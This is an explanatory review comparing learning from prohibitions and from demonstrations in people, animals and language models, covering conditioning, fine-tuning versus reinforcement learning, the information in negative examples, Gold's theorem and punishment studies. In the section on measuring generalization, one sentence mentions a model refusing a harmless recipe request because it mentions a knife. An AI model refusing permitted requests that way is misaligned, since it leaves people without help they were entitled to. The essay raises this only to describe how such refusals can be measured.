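# Learning from prohibitions versus demonstrations in humans, animals and machines

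## What is being compared, and how it is measured

People teach in two broad ways, by showing a learner what to do and by marking out what not to do. Parents, dog trainers, lawmakers and the engineers who train language models all use some mix of the two. Psychologists have long asked, and machine learning researchers have more recently begun to ask, whether marking out the wrong act takes fewer examples than showing the right one, whether the results break down more easily, and whether learners end up with stranger ideas about new cases. These questions are hard to answer in general, mostly because "teaching what not to do" covers several signals that have little in common.

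### One rule taught five ways

Suppose a child, a dog, and a kitchen robot controlled by a language model all have to learn the same household rule, that nobody takes food from the table before dinner.

The teacher can demonstrate by walking past the laid table, sitting down and waiting. She can reward a pupil with praise, a biscuit or a score of +1 for passing the chicken without touching it. She can punish a pupil with a scolding, a sharp noise or a score of −1 when a hand, paw or gripper lands on the plate. She can show a labelled negative example, such as a video of another child grabbing a drumstick, and say that this is wrong. She can also state a prohibition, such as "Do not take food from the table", though the dog will learn little from the video or the sentence.

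*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies the ways people give feedback to AI systems along nine dimensions. Three of these matter most for comparing prohibitions with demonstrations.

| Lesson | Who performs the act | Pleasant or unpleasant | Does it name the right act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | the teacher | neither | yes |
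| Reward | the learner | pleasant | yes, the act just performed |
| Punishment | the learner | unpleasant | no, it rules out the act just performed |
| Labelled negative example | usually someone else | neither | no |
| Stated prohibition | nobody | neither, unless a threat comes with it | no |

A dog that hears a sharp noise when it reaches for a piece of chicken learns at most one thing to avoid. It still hasn't learned whether to lie down, leave the room or try another food, and how much that matters depends on how many other acts it could choose.

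Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put most of these lessons into one formula. The teacher picks a signal $c^*$ from the set $C$ of signals she could have given. A "grounding" function $\psi$ translates each signal into a behaviour of the robot, and the learner assumes that she tends to pick signals whose behaviours she values:

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*)))}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}$$

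Here $r$ stands for the teacher's wishes, written as a score for every behaviour, and $\beta$ for how reliably she chooses well. The learner infers $r$ from the signal. With a demonstration, $C$ contains every path she could have taken. With reward and punishment, it contains only +1 and −1, where +1 translates into what the robot just did and −1 into what the teacher expected it to do. With language, a sentence like "Do not go over the water" translates into a uniform distribution over all the paths that fit it. Interpreting −1 this way requires the learner to already have some idea of the expected act. A startled dog may not have one, although a robot may by design.

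Many real lessons do not fit into a single row of the table. An older brother who looks at the chicken and leaves it alone demonstrates obedience to a prohibition, but an onlooker who does not know the rule sees only a boy walking past the chicken. Jeon and colleagues also discuss the case of someone pushing a robot's arm onto a better path, which rules out one movement and also demonstrates another.

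### Terms from conditioning

Psychologists define reinforcement and punishment by their effects. Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the act before it more frequent, and punishment is one that makes it less frequent. An unpleasant event too weak to suppress behavior is therefore not a punisher, as Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018) note in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*. By this definition, a parent's scolding is not punishment if it doesn't change the child's behavior.

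The same review distinguishes punishment from avoidance learning by comparing the probability of the unpleasant event if the animal performs an act with the probability if it does not. If the event is more likely after the act, this is punishment. If the event is more likely without the act, this is avoidance learning; the animal can prevent the event by acting, and the act becomes more frequent. Avoidance learning therefore combines an unpleasant signal with a specific correct act, a combination missing from the table above. If the two probabilities are equal, the animal can learn only that a place or cue is bad, which psychologists call fear conditioning.

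Extinction is the decline of a learned act after it stops being rewarded. It resembles punishment by taking a reward away, except that the reward is absent whatever the animal does, rather than only when it performs the act.

### Terms from language-model training

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Every kind of lesson for a model makes some answers more probable and others less.

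Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The most common form, supervised fine-tuning, is the machine counterpart of learning from demonstrations. It minimises $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the example answers, which raises the probability that the model gives each answer $y$ to its prompt $x$.

In reinforcement learning with rewards of +1 and −1, the model writes its own answers and a checker marks each one right or wrong. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, write the quantity to maximise for each prompt as

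$$\sum_{y\ \text{right}} \pi(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi(y \mid x)$$

and train models on either half alone. Keeping only the first sum gives positive-only training, and keeping only the second gives negative-only training. (Their title notwithstanding, "negative reinforcement" in psychology means avoidance or escape, while training against wrong answers is closer to punishment.)

A third method uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$). Direct preference optimization, one of the methods compared in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024), gives each answer the score $s(y) = \beta[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ is now just a scaling constant. Training minimises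 $-\log \sigma(s(y_w) - s(y_l))$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, which can widen because the preferred answer becomes more likely, but also because both answers become less likely and the rejected one falls faster.

Models can learn from wrong answers in other ways too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) lists placing them in the prompt as warnings, fine-tuning on them with a mark attached, and having a teacher rewrite them into correct ones. The rewritten answers count as demonstrations.

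### Why two changes at once prove little

*Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* (Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues, 2012) provides a clean comparison. In the experiment, 47 adults saw four abstract pictures, each with its own hidden rule: press a key to win a pound, press to avoid losing one, hold back to win, or hold back to avoid losing. Each picture appeared 60 times, and the correct choice brought the better outcome 80% of the time. Overall, people learned equally well from wins and from losses. *Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability* also found no overall difference, in 75 people. How well people learned depended on the combination of the required action (pressing or holding back) and the outcome (winning or avoiding a loss).

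Peterburs, Frieling and Bellebaum (2020), in *Asymmetric coupling of action and outcome valence*, repeated the task for points with 40 people and found these accuracies:

| | To win | To avoid losing |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 88.8% | 63.8% |
| Hold back | 44.3% | 59.9% |

A researcher who ran only two of the four conditions could reach opposite conclusions depending on the pair. The natural comparison is between pressing to win and holding back to avoid losing, since it sets "reward the right act" against "punish the wrong one", and there reward comes out 29 points ahead. If the researcher instead compared pressing to avoid losing with holding back to win, the threat of loss would come out almost 20 points ahead. Each pair changes both the act and the consequence, so neither comparison can separate their effects.

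During the lessons, half of those 40 people played, and each of the others watched a recording of one player's choices and their outcomes. Both groups then took the same tests without feedback. The watchers did about as well as the players, which suggests that who performs the act matters little by itself. But the watchers also saw the wins and losses, so the result does not extend to a demonstration without outcomes. It does not extend to stated rules either. According to *Action versus valence in decision making*, people who receive careful instructions and ample practice choose correctly more than 95% of the time, whether they are trying to gain or to avoid losses.

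Comparisons of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning have the same problem, because the methods differ in two ways at once. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and is penalised for wrong ones, whereas supervised fine-tuning uses answers from another source and has no such penalty. To separate these differences, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a model on science questions in all four combinations and measured how much of its earlier ability it lost. The model forgot little when trained on its own answers and more when trained on outside ones, whether or not wrong answers were penalised. A rival paper by Lai and colleagues had attributed reinforcement learning's advantage to negative examples. Like *RL's Razor*, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes it mainly to the use of the model's own answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues are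 probably right about forgetting, although they tested the four combinations on only one task.

Tajwar and colleagues measured how well training moved a model towards highly rated answers. Penalising poor answers helped, as did training on answers the model itself had generated, and combining the two helped more than either alone. The benefit was largest when the model had rarely given the good answers before.

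Confounds are harder to avoid in animal studies. Johnson and Wynne (2024), in *Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods*, tried to stop dogs chasing a fast-moving lure. Six dogs heard the word "banana" and got a shock from a collar when they touched the lure. For eleven others, across two food procedures, "banana" meant a treat in a bowl back at the starting point. The shocked dogs stopped chasing within two sessions, while none of the food dogs ever refrained from chasing the moving lure. But the treatments differed in more than whether the consequence was unpleasant or pleasant. The shock ruled out one act, while the food required a new one, returning to the bowl. The shock also came at the lure, and the treat well away from it. The food dogs continued to enjoy the chase, which Johnson and Wynne acknowledge they may have valued more than the treat. Bastos, Warren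 and Krupenye (2024), in *What evidence can validate a dog training method?*, object that the food dogs had not learned any act to replace chasing. The experiment shows that this shock procedure worked better than these two food procedures, but not that punishment generally works better than reward.

An earlier collar study, *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars*, has a different flaw. It randomly allocated dogs to only two of its three groups of 21. Those two groups trained in autumn and winter, while the reward-focused group trained the following spring. The collar dogs also got food rewards.

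### Three measures

Sample efficiency is how few examples or trials a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Experimenters count the sessions or shocks an animal needs before its behaviour changes. For people, they plot accuracy over successive blocks of trials. Guitart-Masip and colleagues used blocks of ten trials for each picture.

A claim that one method needs fewer examples than another means little unless it specifies what counts as one example, which is hard to define for language models. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning used eight answers per problem, while fine-tuning in such comparisons often gets one correct answer. Fine-tuning did worse than reinforcement learning when the two were matched by number of problems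 (about 15,600 examples), nearly caught up when they were matched by correct answers (about 39,000), and drew level when they were matched by all answers (about 138,000). About 98,000 of the 138,000 answers ended in a wrong result and were not labelled as wrong. The model copied them as if they were demonstrations and still improved, perhaps because many of the intermediate steps were sound.

Zhu and colleagues measure performance with Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a problem are right, the estimate for that problem is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With two right answers out of ten, the estimate is 20% for one attempt and 78% for five. The ranking of two training methods can change as $k$ grows.

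Brittleness is the loss of the learned behaviour under a small change of setting, wording or monitoring. Johnson and Wynne tested their dogs once with the word "banana", once without it, once with the trainer and owner gone, and once in a new arena with a new lure. All the shocked dogs passed the first three tests. In the last test, according to the results section, four of the six did not chase the lure; two stopped when they heard the word and two never set out. The abstract says that 67% chased, which looks like an error. Since the last test changed both the place and the lure, it cannot show which change led the other two dogs to chase. Work with rats usually changes only the place. The rat learns to press a lever in one box, gets shocks for pressing in a second, and goes back to the first. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues describe how the pressing then returns, an effect called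 renewal.

With people, an experimenter can withdraw the feedback, as Peterburs and colleagues did in their test blocks, change the room, or leave the room. With models, the simplest change is to reword the instruction. Lin, Sang and colleagues (*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, 2025) found that much of the apparent brittleness of fine-tuning came from training on one fixed wording. When they varied the wording during training, the model handled new instructions. So a brittle result may reflect a narrow set of examples more than the kind of lesson.

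Odd generalization is behaviour in new cases that fits the training examples but not the teacher's intention. Experimenters can test for it in rats by adding a second lever that earns food and never brings a shock. A rat that avoids only the punished lever has learned about that act, while a rat that stops pressing both has extended its fear to something the experimenter never meant to forbid. In people, Peterburs and colleagues tested whether watchers learn the rule or only copy. They showed 20 new watchers a player who chose correctly exactly half the time. Copying alone would have kept the watchers' accuracy at chance, but it rose from block to block.

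Models need to be tested on material outside their training data, and the scores need careful interpretation. Hou and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's mathematics answers cut its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, from 9.2 to 1.1 out of 100. Random guessing among the ten options would score about 10, so the model had probably picked up a way of answering that the scoring program could not read, which is different from losing knowledge. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that many comparisons between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning test whether a model keeps its old abilities, when the question was whether it gains new ones. Neither kind of test detects a model that refuses a harmless recipe request because it mentions a knife. Measuring this requires writing harmless requests that resemble forbidden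 ones and counting the refusals.

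## How much a forbidden example tells a learner

A negative example can teach only as much as it rules out, and in simple cases this amount can be measured in bits, the unit used in information theory. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so a lesson that cuts $N$ of them down to $M$ provides $\log_2(N/M)$ bits.

### One right button or one wrong one

Suppose a trainee faces a panel of 100 unlabelled buttons and knows that exactly one of them starts the machine. If a colleague presses it while she watches, 100 possibilities shrink to one, and she gains $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits. If the colleague points at another button and says "not that one", 99 possibilities remain, and she gains $\log_2(100/99) = 0.0145$ bits. She would need 50 such warnings to gain a single bit, and 99 to be sure of the right button.

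On a second panel of 100 buttons, every button is harmless except one, which sets off the sprinklers. Being told "Don't press that one" gives the learner 6.64 bits, while watching a colleague press a harmless button gives 0.0145. If the learner knows that a share $p$ of the acts is right, the first positive example gives $-\log_2 p$ bits and the first negative one gives $-\log_2(1-p)$. With ten right buttons among 100, the positive example gives 3.32 bits and the negative one 0.15. The two are equal when half the buttons are right. Landing a plane is more like the first panel, since nearly everything a pilot could do with the controls is wrong, while behaving at dinner is more like the second, since most acts are harmless.

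All of this assumes that the trainee knows roughly how many buttons are right. If she doesn't, and whether one button is harmless has no bearing on the others, then either kind of lesson teaches her about only one of the 100 buttons.

The same arithmetic applies to feedback on the learner's own attempts, where the rarer outcome is more informative. A pupil who gets nine answers in ten right gains 3.32 bits from a failure and 0.15 from a success, or 0.47 per attempt on average. A beginner who gets nine in ten wrong gains the 3.32 bits from the rare success. So as a learner improves, being told "wrong" becomes more informative than being told "right". These figures are upper limits, because real feedback is often unreliable. In Guitart-Masip and colleagues' key-pressing experiment, feedback was 80% reliable, so one outcome gave at most 0.28 bits on average to someone working out which of two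 choices was right.

### Twenty-four possible rules

Psychologists usually study rules that cover many cases at once. For example, an experimenter might use a pack of 16 cards that vary in colour (red or blue), shape (circle or square), size (large or small) and border (present or absent), and choose a rule that requires particular values for two of these features, such as "red and circular". There are six ways to pick two of the four features and four ways to set their values, which makes 24 possible rules.

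Two well-chosen positive examples are enough to identify the rule. If a large red circle with a border fits the rule, the rule must be one of the six pairs of that card's features. If a small red circle without a border also fits, size and border cannot matter, which leaves "red and circular".

With negative examples alone it takes five, even if the teacher chooses them perfectly:

| Card that does not belong | Rules it removes | Rules left |
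|---|---|---|
| small red square, no border | 6 | 18 |
| large red square, border | 5 | 13 |
| small blue circle, border | 6 | 7 |
| large blue circle, no border | 5 | 2 |
| small blue square, no border | 1 | 1 |

Each card fits six of the 24 rules, so a negative example can rule out at most six. Four cards could rule out the necessary 23 only if they overlapped on just one rule, and no set of four cards meets this condition.

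The numbers reverse for an "either-or" rule. If the rule is "red or circular, or both", only blue squares fail it. Two blue squares that differ in size and border identify the rule, while a teacher restricted to positive examples needs five. This is because "red or circular" is the opposite of "blue and square", so swapping the positive and negative labels turns one problem into the other. How informative negative examples are therefore depends on the rule. They carry little information when the rule is narrow, because most things then lie outside it.

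### Where people fall short of the arithmetic

Early experimenters had found that negative examples hardly helped people learn concepts. Carl Hovland, in *A "Communication Analysis" of Concept Learning* (1952), pointed out that comparing them with positive examples was unfair if the negative ones had carried less information, and showed how to calculate how many of each kind a learner would need. To make the comparison fair, Hovland and Weiss (1953) gave people all-positive, all-negative or mixed series that each contained enough information to determine the concept. People still found the all-negative series hardest and the all-positive series easiest. So negative examples of a narrow concept carry less information than positive ones, and people also extract less of the information that is there.

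Part of the second handicap seems to be a reasoning habit. In *Interpretation of information that an instance is positive or negative*, Denny and Benjafield (1968) asked people after every card what they concluded and why. People misread positive and negative examples equally often, but the misreadings belonged to one strategy, which gave correct conclusions from positive examples and incorrect ones from negative examples. With the cards above, for example, someone who sees that a red circle belongs might conclude that red and circles both matter, which is on the right track. If told that a red square does not belong, the same person might conclude that red does not matter, which is false.

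Yet when experimenters give feedback instead of examples, "wrong" often teaches better than "right". In *The relative effectiveness of positive and negative information feedback*, Siegel and Downey (1970) had 40 students solve a concept problem. Half heard "right" after correct answers and nothing after errors, and the other half heard "wrong" after errors and nothing after correct answers. Earlier experiments had also found an advantage for "wrong", but learners in them made more errors than correct answers, so they heard "wrong" more often. Siegel and Downey controlled how often the students heard each word and expected the advantage to disappear, but the "wrong" group still did significantly better.

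This does not contradict Hovland, because being told "wrong" is different from being shown a negative example. The card is a negative example if the student had said it belongs, but a positive one if she had said it doesn't, so "wrong"-only feedback delivers both kinds. It also arrives when the student's current idea has failed, whereas a card from Hovland's all-negative series may be one she would have rejected anyway. How students interpret silence may matter too. If they understand the procedure, they can treat silence as the word they didn't hear, and both groups then get identical information. But if they tend to take silence to mean they are right, as people often do, they will be correct in the "wrong"-only group and mistaken in the "right"-only group. This last explanation is a guess that the experiment did not test.

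A much longer experiment had a similar result. In *Comparing the effects of positive and negative feedback in information-integration category learning*, Freedberg, Glass and colleagues (2017) used categories defined by a combination of several measurements that people find hard to put into words. Participants classified 2,400 items over three days while a program kept the amount of feedback nearly equal between groups. By the third day, people who were told only about their errors were more accurate than people who were told only about their successes, who never found a suitable strategy. The gap remained when the researchers also equated the information in each piece of feedback. An earlier study by Ashby and O'Brien (2007) had found no difference between the two kinds of feedback, so the advantage of negative feedback probably depends on details of the procedure.

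### Near misses

The most useful negative examples are those that almost belong. Around 1970 Patrick Winston, then at MIT, wrote a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from toy-block structures. It first received an arch, two upright bricks with a third lying across them, and then a near miss, the same three bricks with the top one on the floor. Only one important thing had changed, so the program could conclude that the uprights must support the top. A second near miss, in which the uprights touched, added the condition that they must stand apart. Further positive examples loosened the description. An arch with a wedge on top, for instance, showed that the top need not be a brick.

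The card game shows how much the choice of negative example matters. After the first positive card, a large red circle with a border, six rules remain. If the teacher then says that a small blue square without a border does not belong, the learner gains 0 bits, because that card fits none of the six rules and so eliminates none. A large *blue* circle with a border is a near miss. Rejecting it eliminates the three rules that do not mention colour, which gives a full bit. Rejecting a large red square with a border then leaves only "red and circular". Together, one positive example and two near misses give as much information as five negative examples chosen without a positive one for comparison.

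The method works only if the learner already describes the world in terms of the features that matter and the teacher knows which features those are. If a negative example differs from the model case in three ways, the learner cannot tell which difference disqualified it.

In classrooms, this kind of contrast appears to help a great deal. Tennyson (1973), in *Effects of negative instances in concept acquisition using a verbal learning task*, taught 260 seventh-graders what an adverb is, using positive and negative examples matched for irrelevant features and difficulty. A matched pair might be "she drove fast" and "she drove a fast car". Depending on how he changed the matching, pupils formed a concept that was too broad, too narrow or otherwise wrong, as he had predicted. When he removed the negative examples, pupils answered the test at random, though if nothing replaced those examples,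 the pupils also had less material to learn from.

The textbook chapter *Attention & Categorization* describes a cleaner comparison in pigeons. Jenkins and Harrison rewarded one group for pecking at a key whenever a 1000 Hz tone sounded. A second group got the same reward at 1000 Hz but none at 950 Hz. The experimenters then played tones from 300 to 3500 Hz. The first group pecked equally at all of them, as if the tone did not matter. The single close negative example made the tone matter to the second group, whose pecking peaked near 1000 Hz and fell away on both sides.

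Pigeons that have earned food only by pecking at one colour peck less at other colours, even without a negative example. Riley and Leuin found the same graded response in birds raised under light of a single wavelength, so experience with colours cannot fully explain it. Birds raised with a single sound, by contrast, responded equally to all sounds. The birds seem to have a prior about colour that has the same effect as a negative example.

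### What positive examples alone cannot settle

In the card game, two positive examples were enough partly because no rule on the list covered all the cards that fit another rule. If the list also included the eight one-feature rules, such as "red", the two red circles would leave three candidates, "red", "circular" and "red and circular". If the true rule were "red and circular", no further positive example could eliminate the other two, since every red circle fits them as well. A single red square labelled "does not belong" would rule out "red".

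A learner with only positive examples can still sensibly bet on the narrowest rule here until a card contradicts it, but the computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no strategy works in general. In his setup, a language is any set of sentences. The teacher presents sentences from one language in any order, with repeats allowed, as long as each sentence eventually appears. After every sentence, the learner names a language. It *identifies the language in the limit* if, from some point on, it names the right one and never changes its answer. To learn a collection of languages, it must succeed on each of them, whatever order the teacher picks.

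*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a nontechnical version of the core of the proof. In an imaginary language $L_1$, one may say "the soup is hot" or "the soup is very hot", but never use more than one "very". The limit is two in $L_2$, three in $L_3$, and so on, while $L_\infty$ has no limit. The teacher can defeat any learner as follows.

1. She presents sentences from $L_1$ until the learner settles on $L_1$. If it never does, it has failed on $L_1$.
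2. She adds "the soup is very very hot" and continues with sentences from $L_2$ until the learner settles on $L_2$. Then she moves to $L_3$, and so on up.
3. If the learner follows her all the way, the sentences together make up $L_\infty$, and the learner has changed its mind infinitely often. It has failed on $L_\infty$.
4. If at some stage it gets stuck on an earlier guess, or jumps ahead to $L_\infty$, she stays with the current language for good. The learner has then failed on that one.

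The difficulty arises because the candidate languages are nested. Each one is learnable on its own, and neither the complexity of its grammar nor the learner's memory matters. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that positive examples suffice exactly when each language has a finite set of telltale sentences that no smaller candidate contains in full. $L_\infty$ has no such set, because any finite list of its sentences has a largest number of "very"s and therefore fits inside some $L_n$.

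With negative examples the problem disappears. The learner lists all the candidates and always names the first one that agrees with every label so far. Labels eventually rule out each wrong candidate ahead of the true one and never rule out the true one, so the learner eventually settles on the true one. In the soup example, one "no" to a sentence with four "very"s eliminates $L_\infty$ and every $L_n$ from $L_4$ upward.

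### Whether children need correction

Gold's theorem became famous because children seem to do what it rules out. A child learning English hears English sentences, so if she came to believe that "Kicked Mary the boy" is also English, nothing she heard would directly contradict her. Yet children don't end up with a language that allows more sentences than their parents' does. Many linguists and psychologists concluded that children must be born with strong limits on the grammars they consider.

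Others replied that children do get negative evidence. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) calls the claim that infants learn grammar from positive examples alone "now-contentious", and cites one work on each side. Gary Marcus (1993), cited in support of the claim, calculated that parents' reactions are so unreliable that a child would have to repeat a sentence more than 85 times to establish that it was ungrammatical. Chouinard and Clark (2003), cited against it, found that parents often rephrase a child's mistake correctly. When a child says "I goed" and her father answers "you went?", she can compare her near miss directly with a correct version.

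Learners can also use indirect negative evidence. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that children predict what adults will say and take a failed prediction as a sign that their rule is wrong. In the card example, if the rule were "red", a randomly drawn red card would be a circle half the time, and ten circles in a row would have a probability of 1 in 1,024, so a learner who saw them would have reason to doubt that rule. But the learner needs to know roughly how the teacher picks her examples. Johnson objects that this doesn't get around Gold's theorem, which covers every possible learner, including one that makes predictions, but accepts that it could explain how a real child avoids "Kicked Mary the boy". A later section covers what learners infer from a rule-giver's silence.

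Johnson's more important argument is that the theorem has little bearing on children. Success in the theorem means learning the language exactly from every possible order of presentation, including orders no family would produce. There is no time limit. Children need to succeed only approximately and in ordinary surroundings, but they have to do it within a few years. By one estimate Johnson cites, a child has learned her language after about 4.3 million sentences. A learner could meet either standard without meeting the other. This argument seems right, and it means that the theorem cannot show either that children need correction or that they are born with a grammar. Answering those questions requires evidence about actual conversations.

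### Speaking correctly without knowing the whole language

For almost sixty years, Gold's theorem suggested that positive examples were a poor basis for learning a language. Then language models learned to write fluently from text that nobody had marked as right or wrong. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) showed that these findings don't conflict, because producing valid sentences is easier than identifying the language. They kept Gold's hostile teacher and changed only the goal, so that after some point the learner must always be able to produce a new sentence that belongs to the language. They proved that an algorithm can do this for any list of candidate languages, even an infinite one, provided each language is infinite.

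In their simplest illustration, the "sentences" are whole numbers and each language is a sequence with equal steps. Some sequences start at a particular number, and others run endlessly in both directions. A learner that has seen 7 and 10 can safely answer 13, 16, 19 and so on, since every sequence that contains 7 and 10 also contains those numbers. It can never be certain whether the sequence has a starting point below 7, but it doesn't need to know this to answer correctly.

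In the general method, the algorithm at step $t$ considers the first $t$ candidates on its list and discards any that lack a sentence it has already seen. It keeps each remaining candidate that lies inside every remaining candidate before it, and takes its next sentence from the last one kept. Eventually, at a point the algorithm cannot detect, every earlier candidate that does not contain the true language has been discarded, so the true language is among those kept. Any candidate kept from later in the list must then lie inside the true language, so a sentence from the last one is valid.

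A learner that always retreats to a smaller candidate may end up producing only a tiny part of the language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that this loss of variety is unavoidable for most collections of languages and a broad class of generators, including those that predict the next token. Such a generator cannot learn from positive examples alone both to avoid invalid sentences and to cover all the valid ones. If it also sees examples from outside the language, it can do both for every countable collection.

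Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Language Generation in the Limit*, built collections of languages for which generation is possible from valid examples but impossible if the teacher includes a single unmarked invalid sentence. They also let the learner ask whether a sentence of its choosing belongs to the language. Any finite number of these questions adds nothing to what the learner can generate in the limit, but an unlimited number helps, and even lets it identify the language in any countable collection. In this theory, then, a learner can often generate valid sentences without correction, but may need correction indefinitely to identify the language.

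Detecting a language model's errors from true statements alone is as hard as identifying a language from examples. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues proved this in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), which treats the set of true statements as the unknown language. A detector sees true statements one after another, can check what the model is able to output, and must eventually decide whether the model ever produces a false one. It can succeed for exactly those collections of languages that a learner can identify in Gold's sense, and most collections cannot be identified.

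One half of the proof is easy, because a learner that has identified the true language can check the model's outputs against it. The other half turns a detector into an identifier by giving it each candidate language as though it were a model's output. A candidate is ruled out if a true statement appears that it lacks, or if the detector flags it for containing false statements. Eventually, the first candidate that passes both tests is the correct one.

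Once the detector also gets false statements labelled as false, it can succeed for every countable collection. The detector in the proof classifies the model as not hallucinating until a labelled falsehood appears among the model's possible outputs, and as hallucinating from then on. This works because the teacher eventually labels every possible statement. The detector doesn't generalise, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a practical one would need. The results on generation have a similar gap. *Language Generation* (2025) points out that success "in the limit" may come arbitrarily late, depending on the language and the order of the examples, so it gives no meaningful measure of sample efficiency.

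## How fast animals and people learn from reward and punishment

A learner that succeeds "in the limit" can take any number of lessons. Animals and people get far fewer. Psychologists have been counting how many lessons they need for more than a century, and the counts vary enormously. One illness can make a rat avoid a flavour, while most players of a computer game did not learn which action lost them points, even after hundreds of clicks. The counts vary partly because a punishment can change a learner in more than one way.

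### What a punishment changes

Edward Thorndike, the American psychologist who began the experimental study of animal learning in the 1890s, thought that punishment directly weakens the habit it follows. Under his original law, quoted in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect* (Postman, 1947), satisfaction strengthens the connection between a situation and the animal's act in it, discomfort weakens that connection, and more of either has a larger effect. The animal need not expect anything, and according to *After the Puzzle Boxes* (Hearst, 1999), Thorndike did not think the animal even linked the act with its outcome.

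Around 1930 Thorndike tested whether punishment weakens behavior as much as reward strengthens it. Young chicks chose among three alleys. One led to a minute in a large compartment with grain and other chicks, and the other two led to 30 seconds of confinement in a small space. The chicks came back to the rewarded alley, but confinement barely discouraged them from entering the other two. In other experiments, people responded to long lists of words with a number or another word and heard "right" or "wrong" each time. They too repeated their right answers but did not drop their wrong ones. Thorndike withdrew the punishment half of the law.

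His experiments did not justify going that far. The chicks' punishment, half a minute in a small space, was mild compared with the reward, a minute of food and company. His son Robert, who ran many of the trials, later recalled that chicks were often reluctant to enter any alley straight after a punishment, and that these refusals did not count in the results. So the scoring left out some of the best evidence that punishment had an effect. "Right" and "wrong" also gave people different amounts of information. Someone guessing a number from 1 to 10 learns the answer from "right", but still has nine possibilities left after "wrong". With only two answers to choose from, Siegel and Downey's students learned better from "wrong".

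B. F. Skinner at first agreed with Thorndike that punishment weakens behaviour only temporarily. According to Hearst, Skinner later accepted that severe punishment could be quite effective, but still advised against it because of its emotional and social effects.

Some of Thorndike's critics thought that punishment makes the situation frightening but has no effect on the act itself. Postman quotes one of them as saying that, for a burned child, the fire is now "flame plus fear, no longer flame plus curiosity". Such fear suppresses whatever the animal is doing near the flame. The animal may instead learn something more specific, that a particular act causes a particular outcome, in which case it should give up only that act.

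The test with a second, unpunished lever, described earlier, distinguishes between these explanations. A stricter version uses a single lever that the rat can push left or right, with shocks for one direction only, so fear of the lever or its location should affect both directions equally. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues reviewed this work and concluded that both processes operate in most punishment experiments, but at different times. Fear is strongest in the early sessions. Once the rat presses less, it spends time near the lever without getting shocks, so the fear fades while its avoidance of the punished act grows. A sudden early drop in pressing is therefore poor evidence that the rat has learned which act is punished.

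Details of procedure affect how quickly an animal learns from punishment. If a tone sounds between a rat's lever press and the shock, the rat learns more slowly about the press, because the tone predicts the shock better. If food regularly follows the shock, the shock becomes less unpleasant. Mild to moderate punishers suppress an act only partly, and their effect can wear off, whereas severe ones can stop it completely and permanently. Raising the strength of the punisher from session to session lets the animal get used to it. A teacher who starts gently and escalates may therefore end up punishing more, and more harshly, than one who starts at a moderate level.

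### When one bad experience is enough

In *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning* (1966), John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever they licked it. Some of the rats then became ill from X-rays or a toxin, and others got electric shocks. The researchers then tested the flavour separately from the light and noise. Rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but drank plain "bright, noisy" water, while rats that had been shocked did the opposite.

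Both groups had been exposed to both cues, so differences in how noticeable the cues were or how bad the harms were can't explain the result. The rats acted as if they had a prior that illness comes from something they swallowed and pain from something they can see or hear. With that prior, an illness has few possible causes, and one experience may be enough to learn from. James Smith and David Roll found in 1967 that a single pairing of a sweet taste with X-rays produced an aversion even when 12 hours separated the two. A rat would be very unlikely to connect a lever press with a shock 12 hours later.

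Species differ in which cues they most readily associate with illness. In 1971 Hardy Wilcoxon and colleagues gave rats and quail water that was both blue and sour, then made them ill half an hour later. The rats later avoided sour water, while the quail, which find food largely by sight, avoided blue water more than sour water.

Such fast learning can also produce an aversion to something harmless. The psychologist Martin Seligman came down with stomach flu after eating steak with béarnaise sauce, and afterwards he couldn't stand the sauce. His aversion fitted his experience, but it persisted even though he knew a virus had made him ill.

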